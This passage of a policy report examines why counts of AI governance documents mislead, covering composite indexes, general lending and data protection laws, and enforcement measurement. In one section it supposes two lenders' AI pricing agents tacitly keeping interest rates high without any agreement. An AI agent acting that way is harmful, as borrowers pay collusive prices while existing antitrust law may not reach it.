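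The dispute isn't over, because the result depends on excess death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington. Ledesma and colleagues couldn't reproduce it with figures from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, whose estimates they consider more dependent on reported deaths. The researchers also weren't neutral, since the study's leaders included staff of NTI, which helps publish the index, according to NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality*.

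Boyd and colleagues in New Zealand provide a more independent check, though they also used age-adjusted excess deaths, from a related set of estimates. They suspected that islands had distorted the results, because many small islands score badly on the index but kept the virus out by closing their borders.

| | Islands | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Average index score | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people, 2020–21 | 59 | 193 |
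| Correlation between score and deaths | −0.17 | −0.53 |

Among islands, the correlation is too weak to distinguish from zero. In other countries, a score five points higher on the index was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Analyzing the two groups together hides part of this association because islands have low scores and few deaths. Confounding can therefore make a measure look worse than it is, as well as better.

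Wealth can make preparation look more effective than it is. Boyd and colleagues cite research on Europe in which excess deaths correlated at −0.69 with the index and −0.71 with GDP per person. Because the two correlations are so close, it is hard to tell whether preparation saved lives or whether rich countries had both more preparation and fewer deaths. Comparing countries with similar incomes helps, and the link outside the islands remained when Boyd and colleagues allowed for income.

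### When a count says something about results

The climate laws that best predicted lower emissions were acts that parliaments had passed. Eskander and Fankhauser also left out laws that deal only with adapting to climate change, so the laws they counted had some bearing on emissions. They followed each country over time, which controls for many of the differences between countries. A count made this way can be informative about results, at least on average. It doesn't show whether a particular law worked, and in the model a country's twentieth law has the same effect as its first.

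The count of 332 federal documents that mention attacks on AI systems has none of these features. It includes failed bills and passing references, covers only one government, and doesn't track changes from year to year. A closer equivalent would compare the number of successful attacks in each country and year with the number of laws in force that require companies to protect their AI systems.

Even then, researchers would face the problem that misled the early COVID-19 studies. A law that makes companies report attacks would increase the number recorded, so the countries that looked hardest for attacks could appear the least safe. Epidemiologists could use excess deaths instead because most governments already recorded how many people died each year. Researchers who study attacks on AI systems have no comparable total.

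## When do counts miss governance that exists?

Counts can also understate how much governance exists. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan has to obey lending laws that Congress passed in the 1970s. Those laws apply whether a loan officer or a computer rejects the applicant, but a researcher who collects only documents about AI will leave them out.

AGORA leaves out most laws that predate modern machine learning. Arnold and colleagues drew this line to keep the archive manageable and focused on responses to recent AI. They give the example of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which isn't in the archive, although guidance on how it applies to racially discriminatory AI could be. If an agency published such guidance, the count for discrimination would go up by one, even if employers' duties hadn't changed.

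Hung and colleagues found that only 87 of the 684 documents mention unfair discrimination by AI, which puts it 12th among the 24 risks. But federal law has banned discrimination in employment, housing and credit since the 1960s and 1970s, and those bans still apply when employers and lenders use software.

### Finance and health care

The exclusion also affects the gaps the study found in finance and health care, since much of the law in both sectors isn't specifically about AI. The gap for finance and fraud was 0.80 on the study's simpler score, because only about 32 of the 160 documents on fraud mention finance. If the researchers added 40 general laws against financial fraud and scored them the same way, finance would appear in 72 of 200 documents, or 36%, and the gap would shrink to 0.64 without any change in the law.

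Companies generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that diagnoses disease, under a system that Congress created for medical devices in 1976. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. AGORA does include some narrower device rules. Arnold and colleagues quote one that requires clinical testing to show that a device works as intended, including in detecting gastrointestinal lesions. A count could therefore include a rule for one type of device but miss the 1976 law that covers medical devices in general.

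This closes only part of the gap in health care. An insurer's program for rejecting claims usually isn't a medical device, and neither is a hospital's scheduling software, so the FDA doesn't regulate either.

A count of federal documents also misses governance by the states. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published questions that examiners may ask about a bank's AI.

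### A credit-scoring model

Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets uses a machine-learning model to decide on credit card applications. The model estimates each applicant's chance of default, and the bank rejects anyone whose estimate is too high.

The main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which applies to both consumer and business credit, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which has long had rules on "credit scoring" systems. A lender's system can use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only if it is based on data about real borrowers and the lender validates it by accepted statistical methods and revalidates it periodically. Even then, the system can't count age against anyone aged 62 or over. Regulation B therefore contains a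 testing requirement for statistical models, though most people wouldn't think of it as AI policy.

Bank regulators also publish guidance on models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, a definition that fits credit scoring well. Under the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, compare its predictions with outcomes, and have independent experts challenge it.

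However, the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards", and regulators won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

The model guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these tools. If a bank replaced its scoring model with an AI agent that read applications and made decisions, the lending laws would still apply, but the model guidance would not.

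A newer framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, does deal with agents. It is meant to help the office's examiners assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. Newsroom America dates it to 4 November 2026 and describes it as a resource for examiners, not a new set of expectations for banks.

The table lists the main federal rules and guidance for the bank's credit-scoring model.

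| What it requires or recommends | Source | Who applies it | Sanction | Would a search for "artificial intelligence" find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't treat applicants worse because of race, sex or certain other characteristics | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CFPB; applicants can also sue | Actual damages, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual lawsuit | No |
| Give rejected applicants specific reasons | The same Act and Regulation B | The same | The same | No |
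| Tell rejected applicants if a credit report contributed to the decision | Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 | CFPB | Orders and civil penalties | No |
| Validate the model and monitor it | Model risk guidance | Bank regulators | None for ignoring the guidance itself | Probably not, since it uses "AI" in a footnote |
| Nothing new for the bank, but examiners may ask about its controls | Examiners' framework | Comptroller of the Currency | None of its own | Only in a footnote |

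A search could nearly miss the examiners' framework, even though it is almost entirely about AI, because the Comptroller's office (OCC, 2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence". President Trump made this the government's preferred term in an executive order of 29 September, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that not every agency had adopted the new term. A researcher who searched only for the old term could therefore mistake some agencies' change of vocabulary for a fall in federal activity. This problem affects AGORA less because its staff don't require any particular term.

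The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank can address a faulty scoring model under credit risk or compliance, so its most relevant policy may not have AI in the title.

### The response to Grok

General laws can also let governments act on a new problem before they have written rules for it. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. About a dozen jurisdictions responded in January.

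Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Two weeks later the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, and California's attorney general was also investigating. The British and European laws were written for online services in general, not for AI.

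X restricted image generation to paying users and then announced measures to stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. We can't tell which government, if any, caused the change, since X also faced bad publicity. But the European Union's specific ban on AI systems that make such images didn't apply until 2 December, almost 11 months later.

But the response came after the harm, and most of it consisted of opening investigations, which don't establish that a company broke the law. The commentary *Grok Is Testing Whether AI Governance Means Anything* argues that governments had largely ignored earlier concerns while courting xAI, Grok's developer. It calls on regulators to use the case to show "that their rules are not optional".

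### Data protection cases in Europe

European data protection authorities have dealt with AI companies for longer. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence".

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT there for about a month. ChatGPT returned with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026. Judging the case only by the final penalty would miss the changes OpenAI had already made.

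Fines against Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, had less visible effect. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. In 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, arguing that Clearview had ignored the European authorities' decisions.

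Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, reasoning that the law didn't cover the activities of Clearview's customers, which were foreign law enforcement bodies. A higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025 and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, the parties were still arguing about whether a general law applied to Clearview.

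The GDPR also restricts credit scoring. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The GDPR allows such decisions only in certain circumstances and generally gives people a right to human review. A European counterpart of the American bank would therefore have further duties that a search for AI laws would miss.

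### Risks that older laws don't reach

General laws work best when AI causes a familiar harm by a new method. A rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether a prejudiced manager or a biased model made the decision. But interactions between AI agents can cause harm in ways that existing laws didn't anticipate.

Suppose two lenders each use an AI agent to set interest rates. Each agent learns that when it cuts its rate the other does too, so both keep their rates high without exchanging messages. Borrowers pay as much as if the lenders had conspired, but the Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies requires some kind of agreement, and a court might not find one.

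Bank guidance doesn't fill this gap. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends checking how a bank's models interact and whether they share assumptions, but it excludes agents. The OCC framework includes agents but doesn't require banks to add up the risks from them. Both mainly cover risks within a single bank, while the danger here comes from what two banks' agents do together.

Only nine federal documents mention risks from interacting agents, although experts consider several sectors highly vulnerable to them. This low count is more worrying than the count of 87 for discrimination, because there is less established law on interacting agents. Hung and colleagues note that questions such as who is accountable when agents cause harm remain unsettled.

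### A general law that regulators stop applying

A general law can exist without anyone applying it. Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, so a lender could break the law through a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group. This matters for AI because a model can learn to use postcodes or spending habits as a substitute for race, even if nobody intends it.

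Suppose the bank's model approves 70% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. Another model predicts defaults equally well but approves 70% and 63%. Under disparate impact, rejected applicants could argue that the bank should have used the second model. Without disparate impact, they would have to show that the bank treated them differently because of their race, which is much harder when the model never received data on race.

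Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for disparate impact claims. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement by the spring, while the regulation still recognised it as a form of discrimination. The CFPB is the regulation's main enforcer. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* adds that the OCC had also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending examinations.

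The Act itself still bans discrimination in credit, so a list of relevant laws would look the same as before. A count of AI documents would have missed both the earlier protection and its loss.

Regulators' ability to apply even the remaining rules depends partly on their funding and on what their examiners are allowed to do. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that a federal judge found the administration's attempt to cut off the CFPB's funding unlawful, as two other judges had. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes recent policies that make it harder for federal examiners to criticise banks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

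The courts may still restore disparate impact. In October, civil rights and community development groups filed the second lawsuit to overturn the CFPB's changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate impact rule, but mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

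## What would a better measure record, and what are plain counts still good for?

Counting mentions takes little work. Once Georgetown's staff had collected the documents, a language model could score more than 1,000 of them on all 24 risks. The count is also fairly easy to check, since anyone who doubts that 332 federal documents mention attacks on AI systems can read a sample of the archive and look for mistakes. An expert's rating of a country's enforcement as "3 out of 5" is much harder to check. Another team can also repeat a count a year later, as long as the scale stays the same.

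Counts are also useful for following politicians' attention. Stanford HAI reports in its 2026 edition that national AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, and a count of strategies is enough to show that. Counting bills can also give early notice of new law. Hung and colleagues found that several measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days.

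A count of zero can be especially useful. None of the 684 federal documents mentions AI welfare, the idea that AI systems might have interests that deserve protection. The 332 documents on attacks range from detailed measures to passing remarks, so that count needs much more interpretation than a zero does.

The language model may have missed some documents, but probably not many. If it had only a 50% chance of detecting each document on AI welfare, and there were five, the chance of missing all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This assumes that its errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if it got the whole category wrong. The count of zero is a reason to ask whether officials have considered AI welfare and decided not to address it or have never thought about it, though it doesn't show that Congress should act.

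Counting the documents that treat a risk in detail can also show where to look more closely. Sixteen federal documents mention the risk that AI will devalue human effort, economically or culturally, but none treats it in detail.

Someone still has to check what is in the collection. For example, the OECD's database of AI policy initiatives lists the OECD's own index of AI policy, labelled "non-binding", so a careless count of international AI policies would include a tool for measuring policies.

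### Indexes that record more than mentions

The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to recording what governments do. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a press release on the index's second edition, the project hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence for the period from November 2023 to September 2025. The new edition separates having a framework, such as a law, strategy or guideline, from putting it into practice through means such as institutions, monitoring, budgets and consultations.

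Where a framework was active, the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. The share varies a lot by subject. In Africa, a count of frameworks would put ethics and sustainability ahead because they had the widest policy coverage, but governments had implemented only about 20% of those frameworks, compared with 66% of the frameworks on labour and skills.

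Governments can also act without a framework. The index found some activity on AI literacy in 106 countries, but only 71 had a framework for it, so a count of policies would miss at least 35 countries that were doing something.

However, the standard for implementation seems fairly low. A consultation is useful evidence that a government is working on a policy, but it doesn't show that anyone has inspected a company. The 55% figure doesn't separate consultations from inspections.

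*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped under AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. The nine findings on effectiveness cover subjects such as public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, open-source models and academic publications. None concerns enforcement, such as inspections or penalties. Middle-income countries score slightly higher for effectiveness than rich ones, 46 to 43 on average, partly because their citizens are more accepting of AI.

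The AGILE Index also shows the limits of counting strategies, since all 40 countries have one. But the index registers some changes that a running total of documents would miss. For example, the United States fell from first to second partly because President Trump repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

China took first place, but on the Global Index on Responsible AI it scores 43.58 out of 100, fifth in Asia and behind the Kyrgyz Republic. Norway ranks first in the world on that index with 74.66. The AGILE Index counts AI development in a country's favor, while the Global Index focuses on human rights. The AGILE researchers work mainly at Beijing institutes and had Chinese state funding, and the Global Index had funding from the British and Canadian governments. Neither fact proves bias, but the choice of indicators clearly has a large effect on which country ranks first.

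The OECD.AI Index covers only OECD member countries. According to a technical paper by the OECD (2026), it has 28 indicators in five components, only one of which is the governance and policy environment. The others are research investment, the wider AI ecosystem, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. The OECD states that the index is not a country ranking or "an absolute measure of implementation", and its description of the index doesn't mention inspections or fines.

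*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most careful method for judging texts. An evaluator lists all the official documents that make up a country's AI policy on a given date, including relevant general laws and budgets. The evaluator then scores them from 1 to 5 on a long list of questions grouped into 25 criteria, and cites the provision behind each score. The criteria include whether the responsible agency has staff, expertise and stable funding, and whether anyone can detect and punish violations.

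Legal force gets its own score, so the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each receive a 5, while Singapore's voluntary framework would receive a 2, even if its advice were clearer than either law. A statute can also lack penalties. Japan's AI Promotion Act lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but sets no fines for private companies.

Prabhakar and colleagues say their method covers only what governments have put on paper. An evaluator can record that a budget promises money for inspectors, but not whether the inspectors visited anyone. The researchers haven't yet scored a whole country, so nobody knows how well the method works in practice.

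| Project | Countries or jurisdictions | Main evidence | Does it observe enforcement and budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 135 | Material collected by local experts | Partly, as evidence of implementation |
| AGILE Index | 40 | Policy documents, AI incidents, research output and other data | It reports no findings on inspections or penalties |
| OECD.AI Index | OECD members | 28 indicators | It doesn't claim to measure implementation in absolute terms |
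| Evaluation Framework | Eight, not yet scored in full | Official documents | No, only what the documents say about them |

Newer work has similar limits. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries are to govern the most advanced AI. Readiness is useful to know, but a country that is ready to enforce a rule may still not enforce it.

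### Hiring software in New York City and the European Union

A more useful record would take one risk in one place and list each part of its coverage separately, with the evidence for each. The table does this for discrimination by hiring software. The New York entries come mainly from Local Law 144 and the State Comptroller's audit, and the European ones from the AI Act, its revised timetable and a count of national authorities. "Unknown" means that neither these sources nor the studies of the New York law settle the point.

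| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Local law, applied since July 2023 | Regulation in force since August 2024, but its rules for hiring systems apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Duty | Employers must have covered tools audited every year, publish a summary and notify applicants | Makers must test their software before sale and manage its risks |
| Test | An outside auditor compares selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark | The maker sets its own measures and thresholds in advance |
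| Enforcement record | The city found one problem at 32 companies where state auditors found at least 17 potential ones; the overall compliance rate is unknown | None, because the duty doesn't apply yet |
| Resources | The department received more money and staff in 2026; the number working on this law is unknown | Nine of 27 member states had designated both required authorities by June 2026; the number of inspectors is unknown |
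| General law | Federal law bans discrimination in employment; how often anyone enforces it against users of hiring software is unknown | The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions; how often anyone enforces this in hiring is unknown |

A tally would record one law on each side. The profile shows that New York has a working law with a poor enforcement record, while the EU has a broader duty that protects nobody yet. It also shows that the two laws apply at different stages. The European maker has to act before selling the software, whereas the New York employer needs an audit of a tool it uses. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* includes this distinction in its taxonomy of AI regulation.

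The unknowns are useful too, because a journalist or legislator could ask about each one. The city presumably knows how many of its staff work on Local Law 144, but finding out how many employers comply would take more work.

Voluntary testing also belongs in a profile. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singaporean programme that matches companies with outside testers for specific concerns, including discrimination in hiring. Enough companies used it that Singapore added an accreditation scheme for testers. None of this required a new law, so a researcher who recorded only legal duties would leave the "test" row blank.

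Entries also need dates. Tanner and colleagues report policy specialists' warning that an institution's role in practice may differ from its intended one, and may change. If a safety institute moved from watching for new risks to enforcing rules, for example, a profile that recorded only its founding mandate would be wrong.

### Combining the parts into one score

Readers like a single number, and the way researchers calculate it can decide who comes out ahead. Suppose they score two countries from 0 to 1 on five parts:

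| | Mentions | Duty | Test | Enforcement | Resources | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Country D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

Country C has the higher average because its many mentions and well-drafted laws make up for having no enforcement. It falls behind if the researchers take the lowest of the five scores or multiply them.

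Multiplying scores makes sense when every part has to work for the whole to work, but not when one part can replace another. In New York, a complaint has to reach the department before anyone there can recognise a violation, so doing well at one step can't make up for failing at the other. But suppose a country has no AI-specific duty (0) but a strong general one (0.8), and enforces it fairly well (0.6). Multiplying all three scores gives 0. Multiplying the higher duty score by the enforcement score gives 0.48, which is a much better description.

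Mentions should stay out of the calculation for the same reason. Country D's lowest score is its 0.4 for mentions, and it would be odd to penalise a country for using few documents to protect people. Including resources is also a problem. They matter mainly because they make enforcement possible, so multiplying by both partly counts a staff shortage twice.

Multiplying the scores has other drawbacks. A country that scores 0.8 on all five parts gets 0.8⁵, or 0.33, which looks poor. Taking the fifth root, which gives the geometric mean, brings the figure back to 0.8. But small errors near zero can still change the result a lot. Raising a country's enforcement score from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the product, and few researchers could reliably tell those two levels apart.

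A floor, like the 0.1 that Hung and colleagues use for depth, reduces this problem but gives a country credit where it has earned none. The geometric mean of Country C's four scores other than mentions is 0. If a floor raised its enforcement score from 0 to 0.1, the mean would be 0.38, fairly close to Country D's 0.52.

The minimum is cruder, but it has an advantage when scores show only an order, such as "none", "some" and "strong". Researchers can assign any rising set of numbers to those labels without changing which country has the higher minimum, as long as they use the same set for every part, but their choice can change which country has the higher average. But the minimum reflects only the worst part, so a government gets no credit for improving anything else.

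Prabhakar and colleagues use a weighted average. By default, each of their five categories makes up 20% of the total. Enforceability is one of six equally weighted criteria in the category "effectiveness and feasibility", so it accounts for about 3.3% of the total. Institutional capacity and resources account for the same amount each. A country with the lowest mark of 1 on these three criteria and 4 on everything else would score:

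(0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 1) = 3.7

A country with 4 on everything would score 4.0, barely more than the first country. Prabhakar and colleagues recognise that a total can hide such a weakness and tell readers to start with the category results. Those show the difference clearly, because the first country would score only 2.5 for effectiveness and feasibility.

### Measuring what regulators do

Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that later studies compare their scores with enforcement actions, compliance records, budgets and public complaints. Regulators could make this much easier by publishing a few facts about each rule every year, such as how many staff work on it, how many companies they inspected and how they chose them, and how long investigations took.

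Staff numbers are probably the easiest figure to get, but they are a weak measure on their own, as the comparison of labour inspectors in rich and poor countries showed.

Speed matters because AI products change quickly, but researchers have to decide what to time. Italy's data protection authority issued its first order against OpenAI about four months after ChatGPT's release and fined the company about 21 months after that. Its response therefore looks much faster if researchers time the first order rather than the fine. A court has since annulled the fine, so researchers who time only penalties that survive in court would have nothing to measure in this case.

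Averages can also make a slow regulator look fast. Suppose a regulator opened ten investigations two years ago, closed five simple ones after two months each, and still has the other five open. The average length of its closed investigations is two months. It would be more informative to report that half of the investigations were still open after two years.

None of these figures is enough by itself to judge whether a regulator is doing well. A rise in investigations could mean its staff are working harder or companies are behaving worse. Random inspections, which don't depend on complaints, help separate the two.

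### Cost, disagreement and missing evidence

Profiles take far more work than counts. Covering 24 risks in 135 countries, with six entries for each, would mean filling in 19,440 cells. If two people each spent half an hour on every cell, the job would take 19,440 hours, or about 12 years of one person's working time. This estimate is optimistic, because finding out how a foreign regulator spends its budget can take more than half an hour.

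The Global Index shows the effort involved. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, it has 68,138 data points, or about 500 for each country. The Global Center on AI Governance assembled more than 150 researchers to collect and validate the evidence. The evidence ends in September 2025 and the launch was due in July 2026, so the index would be about nine months out of date at launch.

Counts can help researchers decide where to spend this effort. A researcher might choose a risk that many documents mention but few treat in detail, one with no mentions, and one that experts consider serious. Profiling three risks in ten countries means filling 180 cells, which at the same rate would take one person 180 hours, or about five weeks.

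People will also disagree about how to fill in the cells. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend that evaluators score independently and measure their agreement before discussing their differences. For two evaluators, they suggest a statistic called weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In one version of weighted kappa, researchers square each difference between two evaluators' scores, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Suppose the average squared difference is 0.5, and it would be 2.0 if someone paired the scores at random. Weighted kappa is then 1 − (0.5 ÷ 2.0) = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Calculating kappa after the evaluators have settled their differences would make the scale look more reliable than it is.

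Missing evidence is a harder problem, because regulators often keep investigations confidential. Prabhakar and colleagues distinguish "absent", which scores 1, from "not scorable", which means the evaluator couldn't tell. This prevents a government from losing marks only because its documents are hard to find or translate. But the evaluator leaves unscorable items out of the average, which can reward secrecy. If the country with a total of 3.7 had published so little that nobody could score the three weak criteria, its total would rise to 4.0. Prabhakar and colleagues require evaluators to report how much they could score, so a careful reader would notice the gap, but someone who saw only the total would not.

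Reporting a range avoids hiding missing information. Suppose a country scores 0.9 for its duty and 0.8 for its test, but its enforcement score is unknown. Leaving enforcement out gives an average of 0.85. Multiplying all three scores gives a result between 0 and 0.72, depending on the enforcement score. The range is less convenient than a single number, but it shows how much depends on the missing score.

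Some indexes fill gaps with estimates instead. Zeng and colleagues estimate missing values from past trends and correlations between indicators, and the OECD also uses estimates. This may be reasonable for data such as the number of researchers in a country, but it would be risky for enforcement, because countries with stricter labour codes tend to enforce them less. A researcher who assumed that strong laws go with strong enforcement would often overestimate enforcement.

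Differences in what governments publish can also distort comparisons between countries. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* says that countries with public data on AI governance score markedly higher on the AGILE Index's measures of institutions, and concludes that transparency drives progress. That may be true, but researchers can credit only what they can find, so a secretive government would score lower even if its institutions were just as good.

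### Writing laws to raise a score

Governments that care about their ranking may write policies to improve it. Erkkilä, of the University of Helsinki, argues that global rankings push AI policy to conform to existing policies and established ideas about economic competitiveness. A government may then adopt what the indexes measure, whether or not it suits the country's problems.

The text of a framework is the easiest thing for a government to change. Since the first edition of the Global Index, the average number of its topics covered by countries in the Global South has risen from 2.5 to 4.7, but 78% of the cases there are non-binding. Many of these governments may be taking a sincere first step, and soft law sometimes leads to binding law. But a government that only wanted a better score would do much the same thing, and we couldn't tell the two apart by counting topics.

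More detailed scales are harder to satisfy but can still be gamed. On Prabhakar and colleagues' scale, a vague promise scores 2, and a provision that details who must act, how and within what scope can score 5. Following the scale could do some good by leading drafters to write clearer laws, but the score will rise even if the government never funds the agency named in the law. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that a well-drafted law can score highly when enforcement is weak, and that an effective institution can score poorly if it works without detailed published rules.

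Regulators can game measures of their own activity too. If a ranking gives credit for fines, a regulator can fine many small firms for late paperwork and postpone a difficult investigation of a large one. If it gives credit for speed, the regulator can close hard cases early. Publishing several measures together makes this easier to spot, since closing cases early would probably also reduce the number of violations found.

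Outsiders can also test a regulator directly, as New York's state auditors did when they called the city's hotline. Repeating those calls every year would cost little, and the city couldn't improve the result by rewriting Local Law 144.
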